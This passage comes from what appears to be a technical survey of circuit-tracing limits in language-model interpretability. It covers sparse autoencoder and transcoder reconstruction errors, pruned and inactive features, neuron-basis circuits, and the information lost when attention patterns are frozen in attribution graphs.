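Depending on the SAE, the regressions explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length and 15–72% of the variance in the error vector. Both figures would be close to zero if the errors were noise unrelated to the activation. Simpler predictors of the length, such as the token or the length of the activation vector, did worse except in the first few layers. The regression also captured more than the tendency of SAEs to give reconstructions that are slightly too short. If it had corrected only for that, the predicted error would have pointed in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine near 1, but the cosine was about 0.5.

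A predictable error isn't necessarily a sign of hidden computation. If the dictionary lacks features for some directions, the error along those directions simply equals the activation, and a linear map can read it off. A larger dictionary could then fix the problem. What the linear map cannot predict is harder to fix. Engels and colleagues call this remainder the nonlinear error:

$$e_{\text{nonlinear}} = e - Bx.$$

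In the middle layers studied, when the dictionary grew but the number of active features stayed the same, the linear part of the error shrank while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. In other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

The nonlinear error also affects predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Adding back either part recovered some of the lost prediction accuracy, roughly in proportion to the part's size. If later layers didn't use the nonlinear part, adding it back would have recovered almost none of it.

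The linear and nonlinear errors differ slightly in other ways. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. The features of the SAE trained on the nonlinear error were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn.

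### Removing the error from a circuit

Average damage over ordinary text doesn't tell us whether a particular mechanism needs the error. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested this with subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and Gemma 2 2B. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the verb that follows has to agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". They built a graph from SAE features and error nodes and kept the nodes with the largest effects on the choice of verb. Then they set all other nodes to their average values and calculated how much of the model's performance remained:

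$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ measures the preference for one verb form over the other, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average.

With the error nodes included, about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the performance. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted both models, and adding more features to the circuit did not make up for the loss. Removing the MLP and attention error nodes did less harm. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes from this result that the interpretable part of the circuit depends on an uninterpreted remainder.

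The errors could not do the task alone either, so the model needed both the features and the errors. When Marks and colleagues removed just a few of the circuit's features and left every error node in place, performance disappeared.

The damage from removing residual-stream errors is hard to interpret, though. The residual stream contains the output of all earlier layers, so an SAE that misses part of it loses part of what the model has computed so far. Removing the errors at many layers also gives the model activations unlike any it normally has. The model could fail for that reason even if no single error vector contained a step of the mechanism.

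Researchers who repeated the Gemma experiment tried to find out how these errors affect later layers. They removed the residual-stream error nodes at the last word before the verb, in all but the last two layers, and the score $F$ fell to 0.13. They then set some later features back to their normal values. Restoring only a feature for plural subjects at layer 18 did not change the score, but restoring the 25 most important features in each of layers 18 and 19 raised it to roughly 0.8. Much of the errors' influence therefore seems to pass through readable features in later layers.

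One explanation is that the model builds these features gradually over several layers, and the SAEs detect them only once they are nearly complete. Another is that the earlier SAEs missed ordinary features that feed into them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also gives the model part of the answer, because features for a plural subject already indicate which verb form to use. We would therefore expect a good recovery even if the errors had other roles too.

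### Evidence that some errors don't matter

Some newer results suggest instead that removing the error can improve the model's predictions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions gave better predictions than the original activations. Its error was almost perpendicular (cosine about 0.01) to the gradient of the prediction, the direction in which a small change would affect the prediction most. Adding back the perpendicular part of the error raised the prediction loss by 0.33.

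But the error still can't be safely ignored. The gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, and this error was large enough to change the loss considerably. Circuit tracing is also meant to explain what the model does, including its mistakes, so if something in the error makes the model predict worse, the explanation should include it.

The size of an error is also a poor predictor of its importance. *ReSAE* (2026) trains SAEs on what is left of an activation after a linear map has predicted part of it. These SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones, but preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced several layers of Pythia-1.4B at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one place in Gemma 3 1B. The fraction of variance unexplained had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and 0.03) with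 two measures of how poorly the combined effects of features accounted for the model's behaviour.

### Where the error comes from

Engels and colleagues propose a simple model of the error. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions $y_i$ with strengths $w_i$, plus a dense part $D(x)$ that doesn't fit into any small set of directions. An SAE with $m$ features learns the $m$ most common directions, but imperfectly, as $\hat{y}_i$ with strengths $\hat{w}_i$. Its error is then

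$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i\, y_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{D(x)}_{\text{dense part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \big(w_i\, y_i - \hat{w}_i\, \hat{y}_i\big)}_{\text{the SAE's own mistakes}}.$$

Missing features are mostly concepts too rare for the dictionary. The evidence for them is good, because the linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow. But they can't explain all of the linear error, since some remained when Engels and colleagues extrapolated their results to much larger dictionaries. That remainder would fit a dense part.

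They attribute the nonlinear error mostly to the SAE's own mistakes. To check their method, they used SAE reconstructions in place of real activations, so they knew the true features. They added random noise either to the input, to imitate a dense part, or to the output, to imitate mistakes. Their estimates of the two sources correlated with the amounts of added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But a similar test on sums of random vectors did not work, so the method depends on how the features are arranged.

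There is another reason to doubt that the nonlinear error is just a training artefact. If it arose because the encoder chose the wrong feature strengths, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for a good combination of the same features, keeping the number of active features fixed. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. The error may instead come from the learned directions, the limit on active features, or the assumption that activations are sums of single directions.

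Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in language models, which could produce reconstruction error. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model stores the time of day as an angle, and an SAE covers the circle with eight evenly spaced features, one active at a time. For a time halfway between two features, the error is $\sin(22.5°) \approx 0.38$ of the vector's length. With 16 features, it is still about 0.20. Two features active together could remove the error, but the sparsity penalty discourages this. With only one active, the error would contain the difference between the actual time and the nearest feature's time, which the model might well use. It isn't clear how much of the measured error arises this way.

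### Features that are active on many tokens

Signals present at most positions are another likely source of error. A feature that represents one adds to the sparsity penalty at nearly every token, or takes up one of the few active features that TopK allows. SAEs nevertheless learn some of these dense features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the two densest features in SAEs for GPT-2 small always tracked position in the text. One was active on about 40% of tokens, more strongly towards the end, and the other on about 35%, more strongly towards the beginning. Many dense features came in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which the paper describes as a suspected training failure.

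In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense features are artefacts. They took activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions used by features active on more than 10% of tokens, and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions used by the same number of non-dense features, the new SAE learned dense features as before. The dense features therefore reflect something in the residual stream itself. The opposing pairs arise because SAE activations can't be negative, so a signal that can take either sign needs two features.

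Some of these signals have recognisable roles. Sun and colleagues found features that track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others that promote words with a particular first letter. One pair of features correlated strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token, although it wrote to directions that barely affect the logits. When Sun and colleagues removed one of the pair, the model's uncertainty changed, but it changed much less when they held the normalization fixed. Attribution graphs also hold normalization fixed, so they would miss most of this effect even if a feature captured the signal perfectly.

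These experiments concern dense signals that SAEs learned. The sparsity penalty discourages SAEs from learning such signals, so the reconstruction error probably contains others, but the experiments don't show how many.

### What carries over to transcoders

SAE and transcoder errors differ because a residual-stream SAE replaces the model's whole state at one point, while a transcoder replaces only the MLP's output and leaves the rest of the residual stream alone. In the experiments by Marks and colleagues, the closest comparison to transcoder errors is therefore MLP errors, and removing these did less harm than removing residual-stream errors. Still, small losses add up over many layers, as the replacement model's 50% match rate shows. Random errors of the same size might have had a similar effect, so the match rate doesn't show whether the errors contain anything organised.

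The division into linear and nonlinear error also means something different for a transcoder. When an SAE lacks a feature, the missing piece is part of the vector that the SAE reads, so a linear map from that vector can often recover it. A feature missing from a transcoder is something the MLP computes from its input, usually by a nonlinear function. A linear map from the input may therefore fail to predict it, even though a circuit should show that computation.

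Skip transcoders, which add a linear map $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the output, take this to the extreme. Training minimises the average of $\|e\|^2$, and at the minimum the derivative with respect to $W_{\text{skip}}$ is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e\, x^{T}\big] = 0.$$

The bias term also makes the average error zero, so the error is uncorrelated with the input and no linear map of the input can predict any of it. In a fully trained skip transcoder, all of the error is therefore nonlinear in Engels and colleagues' sense, whether it comes from missing features or from the transcoder's own mistakes.

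No one yet knows how much of a real transcoder's error consists of missing steps, but one of the SAE experiments suggests a way to explain at least a little of the error. Engels and colleagues used the outputs of SAEs on the preceding components to predict the error of an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and could explain 6–10% of the total error. If the same worked for transcoders, researchers could draw incoming edges for that part of an error node, but not for the other 90% or more.

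## Which neurons and features fall outside a traced circuit?

An error node marks a place where something is missing, but the finished diagram does not show features that were pruned, left out of a hand-drawn summary, or inactive.

The completeness and replacement scores reflect only some of what a graph leaves out. MLP activity that no feature captures ends up in error nodes and lowers both scores. Pruned features lower them too if researchers score the graph after pruning and count the removed nodes as errors. Inactive features never affect the scores. If a CLT reconstructed every MLP output perfectly, the unpruned graph would score 1.0 on both but could still omit a feature whose suppression determined the answer.

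### Neuron activity that no feature captures

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, apart from a constant. Neuron $n$ contributes its activation $h_n$ times a fixed output vector $w_n$, so the reconstruction error at one layer and position is

$$e = \sum_n h_n w_n - \hat{y}.$$

We can't list the neurons missing from a traced circuit, because a feature usually stands for a pattern spread over many neurons, and the features capture only part of a typical neuron's output. The graph has a single error node for each layer and position, which combines whatever the features missed from all the neurons in that layer. For a ten-token prompt in the 18-layer model, which has 17 MLPs, that makes 170 error nodes.

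### How pruning decides what to remove

Pruning ranks nodes with the influence matrix $B$. Ameisen and colleagues weight each output token $t$ by its probability $p_t$, so the influence of node $v$ is

$$I_v = \sum_t p_t\, B_{t,v}.$$

Pruning keeps the top nodes up to the 80% threshold. It then applies a 98% threshold to the remaining edges, scoring each one by its share of the target node's input multiplied by the target's influence.

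Suppose 10 features have 5% of the influence each, 60 have 0.5% each, and 200 have 0.1% each. The default threshold keeps the first 70 features and removes the other 200. Each removed feature has little influence, but if all 200 support the same answer, together they have as much influence as four of the strongest features. The pruned graph doesn't show whether they support the same answer or cancel out.

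A feature's influence is a reasonable guide to its importance. When Ameisen and colleagues turned off each feature in turn on 20 prompts, influence predicted the change in the model's output better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output. But the influence calculation ignores the signs of the edges, so a feature that supports the answer by one route and suppresses it equally by another gets a high influence even though its net effect is zero.

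The table shows what pruning costs on one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 0.12, or about 0.004 per node. Going from 137 to 236 raises it by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node, a tenth as much. Stopping at 55 nodes is therefore sensible, but it leaves about 30% of the input to important nodes coming from error nodes or from features that pruning removed.

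The share that can be traced back to the prompt is probably lower still. If each step keeps 70% of the input and paths average 2.3 steps, as they did in the CLT graph for the capitals analogy, about 44% remains ($0.70^{2.3} \approx 0.44$). This estimate is rough because path lengths differ between prompts and pruning changes them.

### Hand-drawn summaries

Even 55 nodes are too many for a figure in a paper, so published diagrams usually show about a dozen labelled boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams, because leaving out necessary but uninteresting features would lower the score even if the diagram showed everything a reader wanted to know. They suggest comparing similar prompts and discounting the features that appear in all of them, but leave that to later work.

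This is a fair reason not to judge a diagram by its score alone, but a weaker reason to omit the score. Without the score, readers can't tell whether the boxes account for most of the influence on the answer or very little.

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, scored grouped subgraphs built by a program instead of a person. The program takes the most influential features in a graph for Gemma 2 2B and runs the model on several related prompts, such as variations on a question about a state capital. It then groups features that respond similarly across those prompts. For instance, features that always peak on the same word go into a different kind of group from features that peak on "is" just before the answer. The program leaves out features that behave inconsistently, typically 5–10% of the candidates.

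Across five prompts, mean completeness fell from 0.90 for the full graph to 0.83 for the grouped subgraph, and the mean replacement score fell from 0.70 to 0.54. The worst case was a prompt about the diaphragm, whose replacement score fell from 0.63 to 0.45. The subgraphs had 30–50 groups in place of more than 600 features, but kept about three quarters of the influence that could be traced to the prompt.

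The lower replacement score reflects some loss of explanatory power, because the subgraph excludes low-influence features, which count as errors in the score. The summary no longer explains what those features did in the model. Birardi argues that the lower score indicates greater abstraction instead, which would be true if grouping only merged features, since merging removes nothing. A hand-drawn diagram with a dozen boxes would probably score lower than 0.54, although nobody seems to have measured this.

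### Features that the model switched off

Claude 3.5 Haiku can say which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it should say it doesn't know when asked about "Michael Batkin", a made-up person. Lindsey and colleagues traced this difference to a group of "can't answer" features. Features for known people and for questions with known answers suppress this group. To explain why the model answers the question about Jordan, or makes up an answer about somebody else, we need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

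An ordinary attribution graph leaves out features that other features have kept inactive. Suppose a "can't answer" feature fires when its input is above 1, and it gets +3 from features for a question about a person. On the Batkin prompt, that is its total input, so it fires and pushes the model to say it doesn't know. On the Jordan prompt, the features for Michael Jordan add −4, which brings the total to −1, so the feature stays inactive. Neither the feature nor the −4 edge appears in the Jordan graph. The graph would show that the Jordan features promote "basketball", but not that they also suppress the "can't answer" feature.

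Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph and trace its inputs like those of any other feature, but first they have to find the one that matters among tens of millions. Ameisen and colleagues describe a workaround that uses paired prompts, such as one about a known person, Michael Jordan, and one about an unknown person, Michael Batkin. Researchers then look at every feature that is active in at least one of the two prompts. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, so they become candidates for the Jordan graph as well.

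Comparing two prompts only works if the researcher already suspects what to vary. A feature that is inactive on both prompts stays hidden, and a different second prompt would bring up different candidates. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up part of circuit tracing's appeal, the ability to explore a graph without a hypothesis.

Another proposed search, which needs no second prompt, is to turn off each active feature in turn and see which inactive features come on. For a 20-token prompt in Haiku, with 235 active features per token, that would take about 4,700 runs. It would also miss any feature that two others each suppress strongly enough on their own, because when either one is turned off, the other still keeps it off.

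Suppression causes trouble for prompt-independent analysis too. A transcoder gives a fixed weight $V_{ij}$ between features $i$ and $j$, but many large weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features fire together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{filtered}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\, a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

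If feature $i$ always prevents feature $j$ from firing, the two are never active together, so $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j] = 0$. The filter therefore gives the most effective suppressors a weight of zero. Ameisen and colleagues recognise this problem but have no general solution.

### Backup components and self-repair

A model can also contain parts that matter only when another part fails. If researchers turn off a component, others may partly compensate by becoming active or having a stronger effect, which is called self-repair. Ameisen and colleagues note that this could happen in their own experiments, with initially inactive components dampening the effect of turning off a feature. An attribution graph omits these inactive components because they do nothing on the original prompt.

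Backups also make it hard to say what a circuit should include. A 2025 analysis of circuit completeness divides the ways components combine into AND, OR and ADDER gates. The next step needs both inputs with an AND gate and only one with an OR gate, while each input to an ADDER contributes part of the result. Researchers can test for these gates by removing one input from the working model, or by restoring one input after disabling both.

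| Gate | Remove one input | Restore one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | result lost | no effect |
| OR | no effect | result restored |
| ADDER | result weakened | result partly restored |

A method that only removes components one at a time misses redundancy in an OR gate. Removing the first input changes nothing, so the method discards it. The second input is now essential, so the method keeps it. Testing the second input first would have kept the first one instead, so the circuit found depends on the order of testing. A method that only restores components misses AND gates. Using both tests distinguishes the gate types.

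An attribution graph shows both inputs to an AND or OR gate when both are active, but not which kind of gate it is. Suppose a feature receives +3 from each of two earlier features. If its threshold is 2, either input is enough to activate it, though at half strength. If its threshold is 5, it needs both. The graph shows two edges of +3 in either case, because it describes a run in which both inputs were active, and the two mechanisms differ in what happens when one is missing.

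Some researchers test directly whether a circuit leaves out backup components. They call this property "completeness", which has little to do with the completeness score of an attribution graph. Marks and colleagues' score $F$ measures how much performance remains when only the circuit is left intact. The completeness test applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit, and the result should be close to zero if the circuit is complete. If a circuit contains only one half of an OR gate, both scores are 1, because the circuit and the rest of the model can each do the task alone.

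### How much of the model the top prediction needs

If a small part of a model accounts for nearly all of its output, a circuit can leave out the rest and lose little. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how large a part is needed in ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They treated each contribution of an attention head, each MLP output and each step along the residual stream as one edge. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about 5 million such edges for a 100-token input.

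Their method begins at the last token in the last layer and works backwards. At each step it adds the available edge that carries the largest vector, relative to the other edges into the same node. When it reaches a chosen number of edges, it sets all others to zero and compares the resulting probabilities $\hat{P}$ with those of the full model:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2} \sum_v |P(v) - \hat{P}(v)|.$$

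The sum runs over the vocabulary. The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

On several thousand short passages from Wikipedia, about 0.1% of the edges (5,000 in the 5-million-edge example) were enough to recover the most likely token. With about 1% (50,000 edges), the subgraph recovered 40–60% of the probability mass. Going further took about ten times as many edges. The first edges came mostly from early layers, and later ones increasingly from attention heads in late layers.

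The result supports circuit tracing to some extent, since the top prediction seems to depend on a small part of the network. But the small subgraph looks fairly generic. At 0.1% in Qwen3-14B, the most common 20% of components accounted for 80% of the edges chosen across the dataset. Kervadec and colleagues also found that the smaller subgraphs encode simple statistics such as how common a word is. A subgraph can therefore give the right token partly because that token is common, without containing the steps specific to the prompt.

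Explaining the less likely tokens requires a much larger part of the model. Attribution graphs trace only the most probable outputs, so a graph that explains these well may do little to explain why the model gave a harmful continuation a 2% probability. Models also used more edges when they were uncertain about the next token and when the word was rare, which suggests that pruning to a fixed size loses more on difficult prompts.

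These percentages aren't exact limits, because a better search might get the same accuracy with fewer edges. Finding the best subgraph of a given size is infeasible, and the method chooses edges by the length of their vectors rather than by their effect on the output. The edges are also coarser than features, because each one carries the whole output of an MLP or of a head at one position.

### Would tracing raw neurons close the gap?

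Tracing the model's own neurons would avoid the reconstruction error that transcoders cause. However, Dunefsky and colleagues argued in 2024 that an interpretable feature is typically spread over so many neurons that a circuit of neurons would be too large to read.

Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons as a baseline, setting every neuron whose activation was below a threshold to zero and using the rest as features. They had found that neurons are easier to interpret when strongly active, so for the graph comparisons they chose a threshold that made the neurons about as interpretable as the features of their smallest dictionaries. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders both did much better than neurons on reconstruction and interpretability, whatever the threshold.

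The threshold puts neurons at a disadvantage, though, because it creates errors that the full set of neurons would not have. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that Ameisen and colleagues never report the simplest comparison, in which neurons replace the CLT and nothing else changes. Error scores couldn't settle this comparison, because the neuron graph would always have a perfect score. A fair test would prune both graphs to the same number of nodes and compare their scores.

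Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford ran a test of this kind with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of CLTs. They tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on subject-verb agreement sentences from Marks and colleagues. For each task, they scored neurons or SAE features on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-scoring ones. Then they set the others to their average values and measured the model's preference for the correct verb on 40 new pairs.

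Two changes made the neuron circuits much smaller than in earlier work. The first was to treat the MLP's activations as its neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, but the MLP applies its nonlinearity one step earlier, where it computes each activation separately. Circuits built from those activations were about 100 times smaller. The second was a better way of scoring neurons, called RelP. It takes the gradient in a copy of the model where linear approximations replace the nonlinearities, much like the local replacement model, and multiplies it by the neuron's activation or by the change in its activation between two paired prompts. With RelP, about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both the faithfulness and completeness tests, so the neuron circuits were about as compact as circuits built from SAE features.

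The pairing also helps with suppression. For neuron $v$, the score on prompt $x$ with paired prompt $x'$ is

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for one answer over another. If the neuron is silent on $x$ but active on $x'$, the difference isn't zero, so the neuron can still enter the circuit. Without a paired prompt, the first factor is just $v(x)$, and a silent neuron gets a score of zero, like an inactive feature in an attribution graph.

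A circuit with few neurons can still be hard for people to read. Arora and colleagues traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Lindsey and colleagues had studied with a CLT, in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, they found 257 with high scores and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the groups in the CLT study. Arora and colleagues then multiplied each group's activations by a factor chosen between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state", in ways that fitted the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

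The agreement between two models and two methods is good evidence that these steps are real. One neuron was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. But the neuron labels are sometimes imprecise. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un". The 23 labelled neurons are also only 9% of the 257 in the circuit, so the neuron diagram leaves most of the circuit unexplained, as a hand-drawn summary of features does.

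The connections are even harder to read. In the agreement task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to retain 80% of the performance. They say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, but that a later automated pipeline, which groups and describes neurons, largely solves this problem.

The evidence that neurons are as good as learned features also comes from a narrow task. Agreement sentences follow four templates and the model chooses between two verb forms, so a few hundred neurons might suffice there but not for a refusal or a long argument. Arora and colleagues got supporting results on two Gemma 2 models, but they again compared neurons with SAEs, so their results don't show that neurons would match a large CLT, which is designed to shorten paths as well as reduce the number of nodes. Neuron tracing removes the reconstruction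 error, but it still holds attention patterns fixed when it computes scores, so it doesn't explain how those patterns form.

A more radical approach is to train models whose neurons are easier to trace. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) force most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For several simple tasks, the circuits that remained after pruning often contained neurons that correspond to natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them. However, models become less capable as their weights become sparser. In a LessWrong post about the work, they describe preliminary results on using such models to explain an existing dense model, but their main aim is to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size.

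## What is lost when attention patterns are held fixed?

Tracing neurons instead of transcoder features removes the reconstruction error, but both methods treat the model's attention patterns as constants, so the resulting graph doesn't show why the model attended to a particular word. The graph also doesn't show which attention head moved the information.

### Why researchers freeze attention

Attention patterns don't fit into an attribution graph, where the edges into a feature have to add up to its input. A head's score for an earlier position is the product of a query and a key, so single features don't have separate effects on it. Suppose a feature at the current position and another at the earlier position together give a score of 2, but either alone gives 0. The score comes from the pair, so there is no natural way to divide it between two edges. Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing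 scores to pairs of features instead, one on the query side and one on the key side, but they warn that the number of pairs grows quadratically. With 88 active features at each position, the average for the 18-layer model, each head has 7,744 feature pairs for every two positions.

The softmax also makes the weight on each token depend on the scores of all the others, because it divides $e^{s}$ for each token's score $s$ by the sum of these terms over all tokens. A feature on an unrelated word can therefore reduce the attention to "Digital" just by attracting attention to its own position.

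Freezing the pattern avoids both problems, because each head is then linear and the edges between features are well defined. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as separating the question of what the model does given its attention patterns from the question of why it attends where it does. Attribution graphs address only the first question. Later work has often kept this restriction. *DifFRACT*, for example, applies it to an image-generation model and leaves the attention weights to future work as a separate, harder problem.

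### A feature that steers attention but has no edge

Suppose the last token of a prompt attends to two earlier tokens, X and Y, with scores of 2 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ and 0.12. If one feature on the last token supplied the whole score of 2 through the query, removing that feature would make both scores 0 and both weights 0.50.

Now suppose the head would pass 4 units of input from X to a later feature if it attended only to X, and passes nothing from Y. The frozen graph has an edge of $4 \times 0.88 \approx 3.5$ from X to the later feature. In the original model, removing the query-side feature cuts this input to 2, so if the later feature has a threshold of 3, it switches off. But the frozen graph has no edge for the query-side feature's effect on attention, so removing that feature leaves the input in the graph unchanged. If the query-side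 feature only affects attention, its calculated influence on the output is zero and pruning removes it.

The completeness and replacement scores don't measure this loss either, because they are calculated from the edges, which don't include a feature's effect on attention.

Another option is to keep the graph linear by approximating the softmax with its slope, but this can be badly wrong. When a token's weight is $A$, the slope with respect to its score is $A(1-A)$. In the example the slope is about 0.105, so the predicted drop in weight from removing a score of 2 is about 0.21. The actual drop is 0.38. If the feature had supplied a score of 6, the weight on X would be 0.998, and the predicted drop would be only 0.015 when the actual drop is 0.50. The approximation is therefore worst when a head attends almost entirely to one token, and these are often the cases we most want to explain.

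*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the true nonlinear attention weight instead and accounts for competition between tokens in the softmax. It traces how three models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". It found no single circuit for the task, and the circuits changed systematically with the structure of the prompt. A graph computed from one prompt's attention patterns may therefore not apply to a differently structured prompt for the same task.

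### Prompts where the graph misses the main step

In the "DAG" graph, the word "National" may seem unimportant only because it acts through attention. The N is already in the prompt, so the model has to attend to the words after "National", and "National" may help it do that. Ameisen and colleagues' experiments on this prompt couldn't test this idea because they also kept attention patterns fixed.

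The acronym graph is still informative, because it shows how the other three words supply their letters. On other prompts, the missing attention step is nearly the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give this example:

> I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Researchers had already used induction heads, which complete a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, to explain this kind of repetition in small models. A head in an early layer copies information about "Aunt" to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also records that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer has a query that matches this record, so it attends to "Sally" and copies the name to the output.

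The attribution graph for Haiku shows only the copying, through direct edges from features for "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. In effect, the explanation is that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. If the text had also mentioned an Uncle Bob, the graph might show a strong edge from "Sally" and a weak one from "Bob", but not that the word "Aunt" made the difference. Ameisen and colleagues admit that this could be seen as a step backwards from older methods, which could find the matching step.

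The other example is a multiple-choice question that asks which year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which is active on the correct answer, and to a direct path from the letter "B". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The same graph would fit a model that had no information about when the war ended and always picked the middle option.

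Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate further by hand. They found three features that seem to fire on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features are crucial to the answer. They proposed that heads at the end of the prompt attend to the option with the "correct answer" features and retrieve its letter. They also considered that the direct path from "B" might arise because the model tags "B" and "1945" with a shared vector that marks them as belonging together, then uses this tag to attend straight to the letter. The frozen graph doesn't show which explanation is right. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method and recovered much of the attention step for both prompts.

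This kind of failure is harder to notice than the refusal that could not be traced. In the refusal's graph, error nodes covered the scrambled words, so a reader could see that something was missing. The graphs for "Sally" and "B" have strong edges between sensibly labeled features, with no sign that a step is missing.

### Which head carried an edge?

An attribution graph is incomplete even as an account of how information moved. Each edge sums the contributions of every path between two features, including paths through several attention heads in sequence, and the graph shows only the total.

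Splitting this total into separate paths quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, so a path has 13 options per layer, counting the residual stream. Over six layers that makes $13^6$, or about 4.8 million combinations, not counting the different token positions a path could visit. Kamath and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the distance between two features, and that cross-layer transcoders don't solve this.

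The total can also hide large effects that cancel out. If one head adds 2.0 to a feature's input and another subtracts 1.8, the edge is only 0.2 and pruning may remove it. A small change to the prompt that redirects one of the heads could then have a large effect that one would not expect from the graph.

In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, whether the model answers correctly depends on the choice of attention head. They asked Haiku, yes or no, "The color of a banana is yellow?" and then the same question with "red". Haiku answered both correctly. The first answer depended on a feature for plausible properties of things, and the second on a feature for statements that don't fit together. Both features received strong input from features on the word "banana". These input features differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers.

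The heads that carried the edges explained the difference in the model's answers. One group carried them when the colour was right and another when it was wrong. Changing the output of a single one of these heads could flip the answer. A graph that adds all heads together would show "banana" leading to "plausible" in one case and to "doesn't fit" in the other, without showing why.

How many heads typically share an edge? Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, measured this in GPT-2 with ten attribution graphs. They blocked each head in turn and recorded how much of an edge disappeared:

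$$\text{contribution of head } h = \text{edge} - \text{edge with } h \text{ blocked}.$$

On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", more than forty of GPT-2's 144 attention heads were needed to account for 80% of the total contribution to the edges from features for "large" to the answer "small". In a version of GPT-2 trained to attend to far fewer tokens, five heads were enough. Separating the heads' contributions took several hours per graph for the ordinary model and a few minutes for the sparse one.

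These contributions don't add up exactly to the edge, because a path that passes through two heads counts towards both. GPT-2 is also small and old, so the number may be different in newer models. Kamath and colleagues found that fairly small groups of heads carried the important edges in several of their Haiku examples. But even a few heads would matter if they had opposite effects, as in the banana example.

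### Which tasks depend on attention?

The loss is clearest when the model retrieves something from earlier in the text, because it has to select the right place before it can copy anything. The "Sally" prompt is a simple example, but the match between the current position and the earlier one can be much more abstract. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Haiku that responds to rhyme. At the word "gleam" in a poem, the head attends to the line break after "dream". The query contains a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line, and the key contains a feature for a line break after a similar sound. The head then copies the line break, which helps the model predict that the line ends here too.

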